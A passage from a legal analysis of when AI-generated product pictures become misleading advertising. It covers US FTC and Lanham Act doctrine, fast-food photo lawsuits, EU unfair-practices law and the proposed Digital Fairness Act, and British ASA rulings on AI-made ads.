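The rule about proof is harder to apply. A generated café scene with an accurate bag resembles the actors eating mashed potatoes, because the seller isn't offering the café as evidence. A generated clip of rain running off the leather resembles the sandpaper test, and under Colgate it could be deceptive even if the bag is waterproof, because the shopper would believe she had seen water hit the bag.

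An ordinary close-up in a shop listing falls somewhere in between. An online shopper can't handle the bag, so she relies on the picture to judge the grain and colour for herself, much as viewers might judge the texture of the ice cream. On that argument, passing off a generated close-up as a photograph is deceptive even if every detail is right. But the order against Colgate covered tests, experiments and demonstrations, and a still picture of a bag isn't obviously any of these. Shoppers also may not care how an accurate picture was made, as IKEA's customers seem not to have.

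The permissive view looks stronger for plain product shots than for pictures that seem to show the product doing something. For example, a picture of a jacket on an AI-generated model appears to show how the jacket fits, though nobody wore it. American courts don't appear to have ruled on either kind of picture yet.

The comparison with props also fails because an image model has to fill in some details by guesswork, whereas a food stylist using mashed potato knows what the ice cream looks like and tries to match it. Even the appeals court that sided with Colgate thought a prop harmless only if it gave a correct picture of the product. A seller can't excuse a wrong detail by saying that the software could do no better. Colgate objected that the FTC's position was unfair to sellers who couldn't demonstrate their claims on television without simulation. Warren replied that a seller may not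 use a material misrepresentation to make up for the limits of a medium.

### How competitors can sue

The Lanham Act lets a business, such as a rival bag maker, sue without waiting for the FTC if a false or misleading description of goods in commercial advertising has hurt its sales or reputation. The falsehood must be material, and consumers can't sue under this law.

Courts distinguish between ads that are literally false and ads that are true in their parts but misleading. If an ad is literally false, the court can presume that it deceives people. If it is only misleading, a competitor who sues normally needs evidence, usually a survey, that a substantial share of the audience took away a false message.

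A picture can be literally false. Coca-Cola, which owned Minute Maid, sued over a Tropicana commercial in which an athlete squeezed an orange and poured the juice straight into a carton. Tropicana heated its juice before packaging it. In 1982 a federal appeals court found the scene literally false, so Coca-Cola didn't need a survey to show how viewers understood it.

A picture that adds a clasp the real bag doesn't have would probably be literally false too. The picture of the bag beside the small cup is less clear. Some courts treat an ad as literally false if the whole ad unavoidably conveys a false message, but a judge who thought the picture was ambiguous would want a consumer survey. The rival would then have to find out which variants ran and test the right one.

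A picture can also be too absurd to deceive. In 2007 the same appeals court considered DirecTV ads that showed cable television as a mess of distorted blocks, and decided that no reasonable buyer would believe them. By that logic, the errors that shoppers laugh at online often don't carry the most legal risk. The picture of a Van Rysel bicycle with handlebars growing out of its saddle would be less deceptive than a plausible picture that shows a bag at one and a half times its real width.

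### What happened to the suits over burger photographs

Consumers can sue under state consumer protection laws, and several recent suits have been about pictures of fast food. The FTC is less likely to act on such pictures. In its 1983 letter, it said it looks closely before bringing a case about a cheap, frequently bought product that customers can easily judge, because a seller who disappoints them loses repeat business. That incentive is weaker for an online seller whom most buyers use only once.

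In September 2023, a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit alleging that Wendy's and McDonald's photographed raw or partly cooked patties, which look bigger because meat shrinks as it cooks. Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet summarizes the ruling in *EDNY judge doesn't have a beef with Wendy's and McDonald's ads* (Tushnet, 2023). The judge regarded an appetizing look as puffery, or sales talk that nobody relies on, but treated size as an objective fact. The claim failed mainly because the plaintiff conceded that the pictured burgers contained the same amount of meat as those served in the restaurants. The chains' websites also gave calories and, for Wendy's, the weight before cooking.

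Tushnet doubts that the concession should have mattered so much, because customers who think they are looking at a cooked patty will expect more meat than the raw one contained. The objection seems right, since the concession was about what was photographed and the test is what the picture conveys.

In September 2025, however, another federal court in New York let most of a similar suit against Arby's go ahead. The plaintiff alleged that photographs showed rare roast beef when customers got fully cooked beef, and showed at least twice as much meat as some sandwiches contained. Tushnet (2025), in *We have (less of) the meats*, reports that the court refused to call the photographs puffery because people can check whether the meat in them was rare. The plaintiff lost his claim about the amount of meat in the "Half Pound" sandwiches because their names gave the weight and he didn't allege that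 he got less.

The Burger King suit got further before it failed. Customers alleged that its ads made burgers look about 35% larger than they were, with more than double the meat. In May 2025, Judge Roy Altman in Florida refused to dismiss the case. Tushnet (2025), in *Burger King's ads may have told a whopper about burger size*, considers the alleged change in the pictures important. The plaintiffs said that Burger King had shown its burgers more fairly before September 2017, so customers could have concluded that the burgers themselves had grown. A bag seller could face the same argument if its optimizer replaces an accurate photo with one that makes the bag look roomier.

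In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), issued that November, Altman refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other customers. Because consumer law varies by state, they had to show that the differences wouldn't outweigh the common questions, but they offered only one sentence of analysis for the 13 states in their fallback proposal. The suit ended on January 29, 2026. According to Mealey's *Suit Dismissed After Plaintiffs Admit 'Whopper' Ads Used Real Burgers* (2026), the plaintiffs acknowledged that Burger King had made the ads with its real patties, and the company agreed not to seek sanctions against their lawyers.

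None of these rulings decided, after a trial, whether a photograph had misled anyone. But photographing real food helped the defence in two of the three suits. Wendy's and McDonald's won largely because the pictured burgers contained the usual amount of meat, and the plaintiffs suing Burger King gave up after conceding that the patties were real. A seller who uses an AI-generated picture of a burger or a bag cannot argue that it shows a real product.

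Few people would sue alone over a burger or a cheap bag, so buyers depend on class actions. The Arby's court was willing, at an early stage of the case, to include online customers in the proposed class because the alleged misrepresentations were identical. If an optimizer showed each group of buyers a different generated picture, it would be harder to argue that they all have the same complaint.

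### What the FTC has done about AI

The FTC's AI cases have mostly been about sellers' claims for their AI products. In comments to the agency for the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) lists actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about how well their AI worked. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and Evolv sold scanners that were supposed to detect weapons. None of the four cases was about an AI-generated picture of a product.

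The FTC's newest policy document, a statement proposed in July 2026, covers AI systems' answers rather than product pictures. The agency believes AI companies could deceive users by distorting those answers to serve undisclosed ideological aims. It also argues that federal law overrides state laws that demand such changes, with Colorado's AI law as its main example. The public had until July 31 to comment, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version.

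A seller who advertises a bag with a picture showing a clasp that the AI invented is making a claim to shoppers about the bag, and the three-part test applies to that claim as usual. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC treats AI "hallucinations" as a result of technological limits that do not in themselves raise concerns under Section 5. A seller might see this as an excuse for a faulty picture, but the FTC is contrasting an AI system's ordinary errors with deliberate steering by its developer.

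There appears to be no FTC rule that requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated product images, by a 2026 deadline or at all, though some states have disclosure laws of their own. Some marketing websites have given the impression that the FTC set a 2026 deadline for businesses that use AI. Digital Applied, for instance, displays an "FTC deadline" next to a 90-day "compliance window" and fines of more than $50,000 per violation. According to the site's own text, March 11, 2026 was the date by which the FTC had to publish a policy statement under an executive order from President Trump. That date gave advertisers no new duty. Bowling (2026), in *FTC AI Policy Statement*, told small businesses in March that the statement was already out, but the FTC's announcement shows that it issued only a proposal, almost four months later.

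FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has said that this isn't the time for new AI laws and that the agency will enforce the ones it has. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan describes remarks Ferguson made in September 2026, after a series of security incidents involving AI agents. Ferguson rejected the idea that a company can treat its software as the responsible party and said that "audit trails tell the real story". An advertiser's audit trail could include the seller's original photo, the prompts, the image variants and the click figures used to choose which variants shoppers saw.

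## When is a product picture unfair under European Union law?

A product picture is unfair under European Union law if it is likely to deceive the average consumer about the product and lead them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. This rule comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005). Member states had to write the directive into their own law, so a French or Polish court applies a national statute. These statutes should differ little, because the UCPD allows neither weaker nor stricter national rules for most products.

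*Commercial Practices, Misleading* (Max-EuP 2012), an encyclopedia entry on European private law, explains that the "commercial practices" in the directive's name include advertising. A court first checks whether a practice is on the blacklist in Annex I. If it isn't, the court considers whether the practice is misleading or aggressive. If it is neither, the practice may still break a general clause in Article 5. Aggressive practices involve harassment, coercion or undue influence, so they rarely matter for pictures.

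### The blacklist

Annex I lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority doesn't have to show that they influenced anyone. No entry deals specifically with product pictures, but a few could apply to an ad that contains one. If a seller puts praise from an invented customer beside an AI-generated picture of a woman carrying a bag, the ad contains a false consumer endorsement, which the list prohibits.

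Another entry covers promoting a product in a way that deliberately makes people think a particular manufacturer made it. If an image model happens to give the bag a clasp like a famous brand's and the seller doesn't notice, this entry wouldn't apply, because the seller hasn't acted deliberately. But Article 6 separately covers marketing that creates confusion with a competitor's products.

The same list applies in every member state, and only a revision of the directive can change it. A national parliament that wanted to protect shoppers by banning all AI-generated product pictures could not add them to the list.

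### How a picture can mislead when every fact is right

Most disputes about product pictures would fall under Article 6, which prohibits misleading actions. A picture can violate the article by containing false information, such as a clasp that the real bag doesn't have. It can also do so if its "overall presentation" deceives buyers, even if the information is factually correct. The picture of the 30 cm bag beside an undersized cup would deceive this way, even if the listing gives the right width.

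In 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a similar problem under a food-labelling law. The German company Teekanne sold a fruit tea in a box that showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, though the tea contained nothing made from either. The list of ingredients was accurate, but the Court held that an accurate list may not correct a false impression created by the rest of the packaging. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then found the box misleading. By the same reasoning, "30 cm" in the product details may not correct a false impression created by the picture of the bag.

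The deception must concern one of the subjects listed in Article 6, which cover most of the ways a generated image might misrepresent a bag.

| What the picture does | Subject in Article 6 |
|---|---|
| Makes a 30 cm bag look 48 cm wide | Specification |
| Shows a matching purse that the buyer won't receive | Accessories, quantity |
| Shows a laptop inside a bag that can't hold one | Fitness for purpose |
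| Gives coated fabric the grain of leather | Composition |
| Simulates a test in which rain runs off the bag | Results of tests on the product |

The list in Article 6 doesn't include how the seller made the picture, so a generated close-up that gets every detail right probably doesn't break the article just because shoppers mistake it for a photograph. American law may be stricter here, as the ruling on Colgate-Palmolive's undisclosed use of plexiglass suggests.

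The picture must also be likely to change a "transactional decision". In a 2013 case about an Italian supermarket's offer on a laptop, the Court of Justice ruled that this covers choices directly linked to a purchase, such as going into the shop. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the UCPD extends it to clicking on a link or continuing to scroll through a feed. On that reading, a misleading picture can break the law by attracting clicks, the result an optimizer maximizes, even if nobody buys the bag.

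### What the seller leaves out

Under Article 7, a trader also misleads consumers by leaving out or obscuring information they need for an informed decision. An ad that presents a product and its price so that people can buy it must give the product's main characteristics, as far as the medium allows. A small phone ad has less room for details such as a bag's dimensions than a shop listing does, and courts consider both the limited space and any steps the trader took to provide the information elsewhere. In a 2011 ruling on a Swedish travel company's newspaper ad, the Court of Justice accepted that an ad may sometimes give only some characteristics and refer readers to a website for the rest. Such a link can supply missing information, but it doesn't excuse a deceptive picture.

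Article 7 applies to ambiguous information too. If a picture shows three storage boxes and the listing doesn't state how many come with an order, a shopper can't tell what she is paying for. It is less certain whether a seller must disclose that a picture is AI-generated. Information that other EU laws require in advertising counts as material, and the label that the AI Act requires on some AI-made images could be included in this.

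### What professional diligence adds

The general clause in Article 5 covers practices that the more specific rules miss. It applies only if the trader fell short of professional diligence, which is the skill and care that people can reasonably expect in that line of business, in keeping with honest market practice or good faith. The practice must also be likely to distort consumers' decisions materially, by noticeably weakening their ability to make an informed choice. An authority that finds a picture misleading under Article 6 doesn't need to consider diligence.

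This clause could affect how a seller runs an optimizer. According to the 2021 guidance, professional diligence means that traders should take appropriate steps to make sure the design of their websites and apps doesn't distort consumers' decisions. A comparable duty for generated images might require a seller to compare variants with the bag before showing them, or to withdraw a variant once buyers complain about the size. No court appears to have set such a standard yet, so it is unclear how many pictures a seller would have to inspect if the software produced thousands.

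The European Commission's guidance covers images most directly in connection with environmental claims, where pictures, colours and layout should accurately represent the scale of the benefit. A generated forest behind a bag might suggest that the bag is good for the environment, even if the software added the trees only because earlier pictures with trees got more clicks. The same principle could sensibly apply to size or capacity, but the guidance is the Commission's view and does not bind courts.

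### Whose understanding counts

The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. Courts decide how such a person would see a picture by judgment rather than statistics, so they do not have to order a survey.

The law assumes that the average consumer is not easily fooled. In 1995 the Court of Justice considered Mars ice-cream bars whose wrappers were marked "+10%" on a coloured band that covered more than a tenth of the wrapper. The Court thought reasonably cautious shoppers would know that the band's size needn't match the extra quantity. Shoppers have better reason to trust a bag's proportions in a picture, because the picture is supposed to show what the bag looks like. In 2024 the Court added, in a case about loans sold together with insurance, that the average-consumer standard allows for cognitive biases. An authority could use that ruling to argue that even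 an attentive shopper may trust a vivid picture over a number. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) also permits exaggeration that nobody takes literally, so a seller could safely show the bag floating over Paris.

If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts consider an average member of that group instead. If software shows the enlarged bag only to shoppers who rarely check dimensions, the average member of that group would probably miss the "30 cm" in the listing. The 2021 guidance suggests that, for highly personalized practices, the standard could be the perspective of the single person who saw the ad. To apply either standard, an authority would need to find out how the software grouped people, which may be hard if the groups exist only as numbers in a model.

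The UCPD gives extra protection to clearly identifiable groups especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity", if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. The Commission's guidance treats this list as open and includes vulnerability that depends on circumstances. On that reading, the tendency to buy on impulse, which Lu and colleagues' system uses to sort shoppers, might count as a vulnerability. A trader whose software scored people on it would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the effect.

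### Who has to prove what

Article 12 requires member states to empower courts or regulators to order a trader to prove a factual claim, where appropriate in the circumstances, and to treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. A picture of a laptop sliding into a bag is a factual claim about the bag's capacity, so a court or regulator can ask the seller to show that the laptop fits.

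Unlike the FTC's rule on evidence, Article 12 doesn't require the seller to have proof before making the claim, so a seller who measured the bag only after a complaint might still satisfy it. The article also doesn't give authorities a general right to see the discarded variants or the click figures used to choose the picture.

### What a buyer can claim when the product doesn't match

A buyer whose bag is smaller than it looked in the picture also has a claim under the sales contract. The EU's 2019 Sale of Goods Directive, which has applied through national laws since January 2022, requires goods to match the description in the contract. They must also have the qualities a buyer can reasonably expect, given public statements by the seller or manufacturer, particularly in advertising. The directive doesn't single out pictures, but a picture in a listing probably counts as part of the description,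 a public statement or both. The buyer doesn't have to show that the seller was dishonest or careless.

A seller can avoid being bound by a public statement if the seller didn't know and couldn't reasonably have known about it, if the seller corrected it in a comparable way before the sale, or if it couldn't have influenced the buyer. The first defence could matter when a platform automatically alters a seller's photo, as Meta's tool did with the Van Rysel bicycle. It would be weaker if the seller could have previewed the result.

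A general notice that "AI-generated pictures may differ from the product" would probably not protect the seller. If a product falls short of what buyers can normally expect, the seller has to point out the particular shortcoming before the sale, and the buyer has to accept it expressly and separately.

The usual remedies are repair and replacement. Neither can turn a 30 cm bag into a 48 cm one, so the buyer would normally ask for a price reduction or a refund. If she ends the contract because the bag doesn't match, the seller pays for the return. She can instead use the EU's general right to cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but then she often pays the return postage. Returns that cost the seller less make misleading pictures more profitable, so buyers who choose this easier route may give sellers more reason to use them.

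### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the UCPD with a regulation, numbered COM(2026) 1100. According to the opening memorandum of the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would keep the substance of the UCPD, including the general clause, the rules on misleading practices and the blacklist. A regulation applies directly, so one text would replace 27 national versions.

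The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to negotiate the proposal before it can become law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the act would apply 12 months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert comments, states that the whole act should be binding by 2030 at the latest.

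The new rules listed in the memorandum cover dark patterns (designs that manipulate users), influencer marketing, unfair personalization, practices that maximize spending, addictive design, price marketing and fairness in contracts. The list does not include generated product images or the selection of ads by their clicks. The rules on addictive design come closest to engagement optimization, but they concern features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which users would be able to switch off. A misleading picture of a bag would mainly fall under the provisions carried over from the UCPD.

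Article 10 might also apply. It would prohibit traders from designing or operating websites and apps "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, but only for online platforms. A shop would arguably break Article 10 if it let software choose its main product picture and the software picked a misleading one. However, the rule is about interfaces, and its blacklist consists of design patterns. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) gave fake notifications and free trials that quietly become paid subscriptions as examples. Whether Article 10 covers a single misleading picture may make little difference, because Article 6 of the UCPD already prohibits it.

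The Commission could add new patterns to this part of the blacklist without a full legislative process. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but think it should cover the whole list, not only digital design. Under the narrower power, if regulators found that a certain kind of generated image regularly deceived shoppers, the Commission could blacklist it quickly only by treating it as an interface feature.

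The proposal also rewords the test for vulnerable groups. Article 5(3) would cover disability, age, credulity and "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues see this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But the gravity requirement is strict. Grief or serious debt might meet it, while a habit of buying on impulse probably wouldn't. The new text could be narrower in this respect than the 2021 guidance.

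Article 12 of the proposal would ban ads targeted by profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Purchasing power and responsiveness to promotions are not normally sensitive data, so a seller could still use them to choose pictures for adults. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, but Article 12 of the proposal doesn't include one.

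Enforcement would change more than the standard for pictures would. The Commission could investigate "widespread infringements with a Union dimension" and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The current rules on cross-border enforcement define these as infringements that cause harm in at least two thirds of member states, together containing at least two thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would keep a lower maximum fine, set at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned. A company with a turnover of €10 billion worldwide and €1 billion in those countries could face a fine of up to €600 million from the Commission, while the national maximum might be only €40 million. The Commission might pursue a large brand that used the same misleading picture across Europe, but it would be unlikely to pursue one small bag seller.

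### The debate over the proposal

Consumer groups and many academics support the proposal. The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) expects clearer guardrails, according to its *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*. Christoph Busch, a law professor in Osnabrück, thinks the proposal fills gaps left by the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. He and his colleagues see it as an important adaptation to changing digital markets, provided that authorities enforce it consistently.

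Some supporters wanted the proposal to go further. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the digital rights network EDRi, objects that it leaves too much work to users. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, warns that one of its rules could become the new cookie banner and that some limits would protect only minors. The objection about leaving work to users applies especially to product pictures, because users who can switch off endless scrolling once they notice it still can't opt out of a misleading picture they have no reason to doubt.

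Domínguez de Olazábal reports that, according to the impact assessment, the measures could prevent an estimated €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year. That figure covers all the proposed measures together and includes the value of lost time, so it can't be used to tell how much misleading pictures cost.

Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation that the EU already has the rules it needs, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Peters (2026) makes the same argument for the industry association CCIA in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, and contrasts the proposed act with the Commission's promise to cut red tape. CIPL (2026), a data-policy think tank, argued in May that existing law protects vulnerable people and that another layer of rules would add fragmentation.

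The usual reply is that existing law is too vague to enforce. SVRV's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, argues that enforcement "can only be as good as the rules to be enforced". It cites the uncertain reach of the Digital Services Act's ban on dark patterns. For product pictures, the companies have the better argument about the prohibition itself, since Article 6 already covers a picture that makes a bag look bigger than it is, but their argument is weaker on evidence and on what a trader must do to prevent such pictures.

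Several groups addressed those two points before the Commission published its text. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argued that manipulative design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement, which suggests that authorities should look at a company's incentives as well as its finished ads. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) proposed making fairness by design part of professional diligence and adjusting the burden of proof in consumers' favour. EDRi (2026) wanted companies to keep design logs and run fairness tests, and wanted regulators to have access to optimization data. For misleading product pictures, such access might help more than another prohibition, because a regulator could check whether the software had replaced an accurate picture of the bag with one that made it look bigger.

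## Where does a flattering picture become a false one?

Regulators that have ruled on AI-made ads ask what shoppers would take the pictures to mean and whether the seller can back that up. So far they have not treated the use of AI as an offence in itself or accepted it as an excuse. The clearest example is a British decision about a toy dog.

### A robot puppy and an imaginary cobbler

In January 2026 a seller trading as WiggyDog advertised a robot puppy called Wuffy on Meta's platforms. In the video, a brown puppy climbed out of a toy box, licked someone's hand and moved its head, while a white one wagged its tail. A voice-over in the character of a grandmother claimed that the toy sat on command, walked around the house and had "completely fooled" a neighbour who was a vet. Twenty-two people complained to the UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) that the ad exaggerated how the toy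 looked and what it could do.

People who ordered a Wuffy got something much simpler than the advertised product. According to STV News' *‘Robot puppy’ Facebook ad banned as customers report being misled*, Laura Merriman ordered two from TikTok Shop, priced at £12.99, and neither the colour nor the shape matched the advertising. ITV News reporters also bought one there, and it could only move backwards and forwards and squeak.

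The ASA upheld the complaints in March 2026. It first concluded that viewers would understand from the voice-over and scenes that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog. It then looked for evidence of this, but WiggyDog had supplied none, replying only that it had withdrawn the ad and was reviewing its compliance procedures. The ASA therefore found the ad misleading, unsubstantiated and exaggerated.

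The ASA never established how WiggyDog had made the footage, and described the animals as "real and/or AI-generated puppies". It didn't need to, because the footage didn't show the toy in either case. It also didn't need to test a Wuffy, because the British advertising code makes the advertiser responsible for holding the evidence. It is less clear whether the footage alone would have been enough to make the ad misleading, because the voice-over made the same claims. But the ASA told the company not to suggest "through claims or images" that its product looked or behaved like a real dog. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) advises caution about using AI-generated imagery in place of the actual product.

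In April 2025, the ASA ruled on a Facebook ad and a website for Henry's Boots that pictured a person who didn't exist. Both told the story of a cobbler who had made shoes for over thirty years and was closing his workshop, and they offered up to 80% off. They showed a man making shoes, and the ad also showed a fictitious newspaper with the headline "Henry's final farewell". The ASA understood that the images were AI-generated and opened the case itself. The seller never replied. With no evidence that Henry had made the boots or that any business was closing, the ASA found both claims misleading. It also objected to an unproven lifetime guarantee and a missing business address.

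The images of the workshop were misleading because they supported a false story about how the boots were made. Nobody alleged that the boots looked different from their pictures. Article 6 of the UCPD also covers the method of manufacture, so the same pictures could break EU law. Osborne Clarke (2025) considers the ruling significant because it shows that the ASA is paying attention to AI in advertising.

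Jessica Tye, who manages regulatory projects at the ASA, told ITV News that the Wuffy investigation shows "our existing rules are fit for purpose". The code has no rules specific to AI, and it doesn't require advertisers to disclose that they used it. The ASA's 2026 guidance on AI-generated content takes the same approach, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Mondaq's *ASA and CAP Annual Report 2025* reports that the ASA handled a growing number of complaints about AI-generated ads that year.

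In a gambling case from September 2026, a marketing affiliate had made a TikTok ad for the betting company Midnite around an AI-generated man who looked under 25. The affiliate argued that the man had no age because he didn't exist. *ASA Bans a Midnite TikTok Ad Built Around an AI Character* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the ASA banned the ad because of his "casual and youthful presentation". The case was about gambling rules, but the ASA would probably also reject a seller's argument that an AI-generated bag has no real size.

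Tye is right that the ASA can find a breach without special rules for AI, but stopping the seller is harder. The ASA can't impose fines, and in its ruling it could identify the people behind Henry's Boots only as "person(s) unknown". It referred them to the compliance team of its sister body, the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the code.

These decisions are also a fair guide to how an EU authority might reason. Most of the code's rules on misleading ads came from regulations that put the UCPD into British law, and Parliament restated those regulations, with some changes, in a 2024 act. EU courts don't have to follow the ASA, but the questions it asked about the Wuffy video closely resemble those under Article 6.

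### Earlier rulings on retouched cosmetics ads

The ASA was ruling on flattering photographs long before AI image generators existed. In 2009 it ruled against an ad for an Olay eye cream because the manufacturer had retouched the skin around the model Twiggy's eyes. In 2011 it banned ads for two L'Oréal foundations, featuring Julia Roberts and Christy Turlington, because L'Oréal couldn't show that the make-up could produce the smooth skin in the pictures without retouching. In 2021 it took the same view of influencers who had promoted tanning products on Instagram using filters that made their skin look darker.

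In all of these cases, the retouching changed what the product was supposed to improve. CAP's guidance on cosmetics is less strict about other changes, such as removing a few stray hairs or correcting the lighting, as long as the picture still gives a fair idea of the product's effect. The same approach would work for a bag or a coat. A seller would have the most freedom to change the parts of a picture that shoppers don't use to judge the product.

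In a 2026 decision, the ASA found Airbrush UK's ads for a hair-styling tool, the Airbrush 5-in-1, misleading. The ads included videos of women who appeared to be styling their hair with it but were using other tools, at least one of them branded Beauty Works. The ASA thought viewers would take the women to be using and endorsing the advertised product. The decision doesn't mention AI, but if a seller showed an AI-generated woman styling her hair with the tool, viewers would make much the same mistake, because no real person would have used the tool in the ad.

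### What the American self-regulator thinks of virtual influencers

The National Advertising Division (NAD) has taken a firm position on AI-generated people who recommend products. An NAD vice president argued in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product" or experienced its benefits.

In *Digital Replicas, Synthetic Performers, and Advertising Law*, NAD attorney Laura Protzmann (2026) explains how advertising law applies to "synthetic performers", AI-made characters who aren't based on a real person. These characters may appear in ads, but everything they say about the product must be accurate, and they may not claim to be human or to speak from experience. Even without such a claim, an ad may mislead shoppers if they would reasonably take the character for a real customer. Protzmann adds that an "AI-generated"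 label wouldn't fix a false endorsement, because the label would contradict the ad's main message.

Protzmann's article describes NAD's thinking rather than a decision in a case, and companies follow NAD's recommendations voluntarily. But NAD has taken a similar approach to images in its cases. In February 2026, it recommended that PrettyBoy, a men's skincare company, modify or discontinue claims that included before-and-after photographs (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Recommends PrettyBoy Modify or Discontinue Certain Skincare Claims*, 2026). According to Kilpatrick's *No Substitute for Substance*, before-and-after images are objective performance claims that advertisers need to support with reliable tests. NAD rejected one advertiser's reliance on a National Eczema Association seal because the advertiser hadn't disclosed how the association tested the products.

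A generated "after" picture would be even weaker evidence than a real before-and-after pair, which at least records what happened to one person.

NAD has also considered a demonstration that made a real product look better than it was. In December 2023 Google released a video in which its AI model Gemini appeared to respond to speech and live video in real time. Google had actually used still images and text prompts, and had shortened the answers and the delays. Advertising Week's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* reports that NAD didn't think a brief on-screen note, "sequences shortened throughout", was enough to correct the impression. Google voluntarily unlisted the video.

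### Japan's law and generated food

Japan's Act against Unjustifiable Premiums and Misleading Representations prohibits businesses from presenting goods as significantly better than they are. The word "significantly" leaves room for ordinary sales talk. The Consumer Affairs Agency can demand evidence for a claim about quality, normally within 15 days, and can treat the claim as misleading if the business doesn't supply adequate evidence.

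Restaurants now use AI for menus and signs, according to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Images Spread to Restaurant Menus in Japan*. One takoyaki (octopus ball) restaurant in the report turns ordinary photos of its dishes into advertisements with rising steam and a glossy finish. It tells staff to prepare each dish to match the picture, including the number of pieces, the arrangement of the sauces and the slice of lemon. Changing the product to match the picture is a second way to achieve product fidelity, but few online sellers could do this with goods already made in a factory.

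gen-ai.news' *AI-Generated Food Photos are Causing Concern in Japan* (2026) considers it unclear whether the law fully covers synthetic images, because its authors had photography and manual retouching in mind. The article found no major enforcement action over AI food pictures as of November.

The law probably covers AI-generated images, because it regulates representations regardless of the technique used to make them. In 2018 the agency issued an order against McDonald's Japan over advertising for roast beef burgers. The advertising showed slices of beef cut from a solid block, but much of the meat in the burgers was smaller pieces bound together. A generated picture of the same block would have misled customers in the same way. The agency's response to extra gloss and steam is harder to predict, because these may count as ordinary sales talk.

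### Seven pictures of one apron

To see where the line falls, suppose a seller offers a blue kitchen apron, 70 cm long, made of a thin cotton-polyester blend. It comes with nothing else and isn't stain-resistant. The seller starts from an honest photo and asks an AI tool for seven versions.

| Change to the picture | Implied claim | Material? | Result under US and EU law | Settled or arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
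| Corrected lighting | The apron is this shade of blue | Yes | Lawful if the shade is right | Settled |
| Invented kitchen behind it | The apron is for cooking | Barely | Lawful | Settled for a neutral scene |
| Kitchen that makes it look larger | It is about 90 cm long | Yes | Misleading | Settled in principle, arguable for small errors |
| Richer fabric texture | It is thick, or made of linen | Yes | Misleading if it suggests a different cloth | Arguable if the cloth just looks nicer |
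| Matching oven glove | The glove is included | Yes | Misleading if shoppers expect to receive it | Arguable, depending on the scene |
| Apron on a generated woman | It hangs and fits like this | Usually | Lawful in the EU if the fit is right, probably also in the US | Arguable |
| Generated cook with a spotless shirt | It keeps sauce off, and someone found this out | Yes | Misleading without evidence | Settled for the first claim, arguable for the second |

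Correcting the lighting can make a picture more truthful. A blue apron photographed under a yellow bulb may look green, and software can restore the colour a buyer would see in daylight. The correction becomes a false claim if the software goes further and makes a dull blue look bright. Buyers choose aprons partly by colour, so the difference is material.

An invented kitchen shows shoppers what the apron is for and little else. No reasonable buyer cares whether the kitchen exists. But a background can also imply a claim about the product, as the workshop did in the Henry's Boots ads. If the tool showed several chefs wearing the apron in a busy restaurant kitchen, some shoppers might conclude that it was made for professionals.

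In the third picture, the apron hangs from the edge of a worktop and reaches the floor. Kitchen worktops are usually about 90 cm high, so a shopper would think the apron is about 90 cm long, 29% longer than it is. The FTC treats size as a central characteristic, and Article 6 of the UCPD covers it as part of a product's specification. Neither the FTC nor the UCPD sets a percentage at which a distortion becomes unlawful. An apron that looks 72 cm long wouldn't change anyone's decision, but it is unclear whether the limit is nearer 75 or 80 cm.

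Texture is harder to judge because it mixes facts with taste. If the picture shows the thick, uneven threads of linen, it misrepresents what the apron is made of, and a description that says "cotton and polyester" may not correct that. If the threads just look crisper than they would to the eye, the seller could argue that the picture only makes the cloth attractive, and the FTC seldom acts on subjective claims about appearance and feel. The L'Oréal rulings suggest a stricter view, that any improvement to the cloth itself would need support, because shoppers look at a close-up to judge the cloth, much as they looked at Julia Roberts's skin to judge the foundation.

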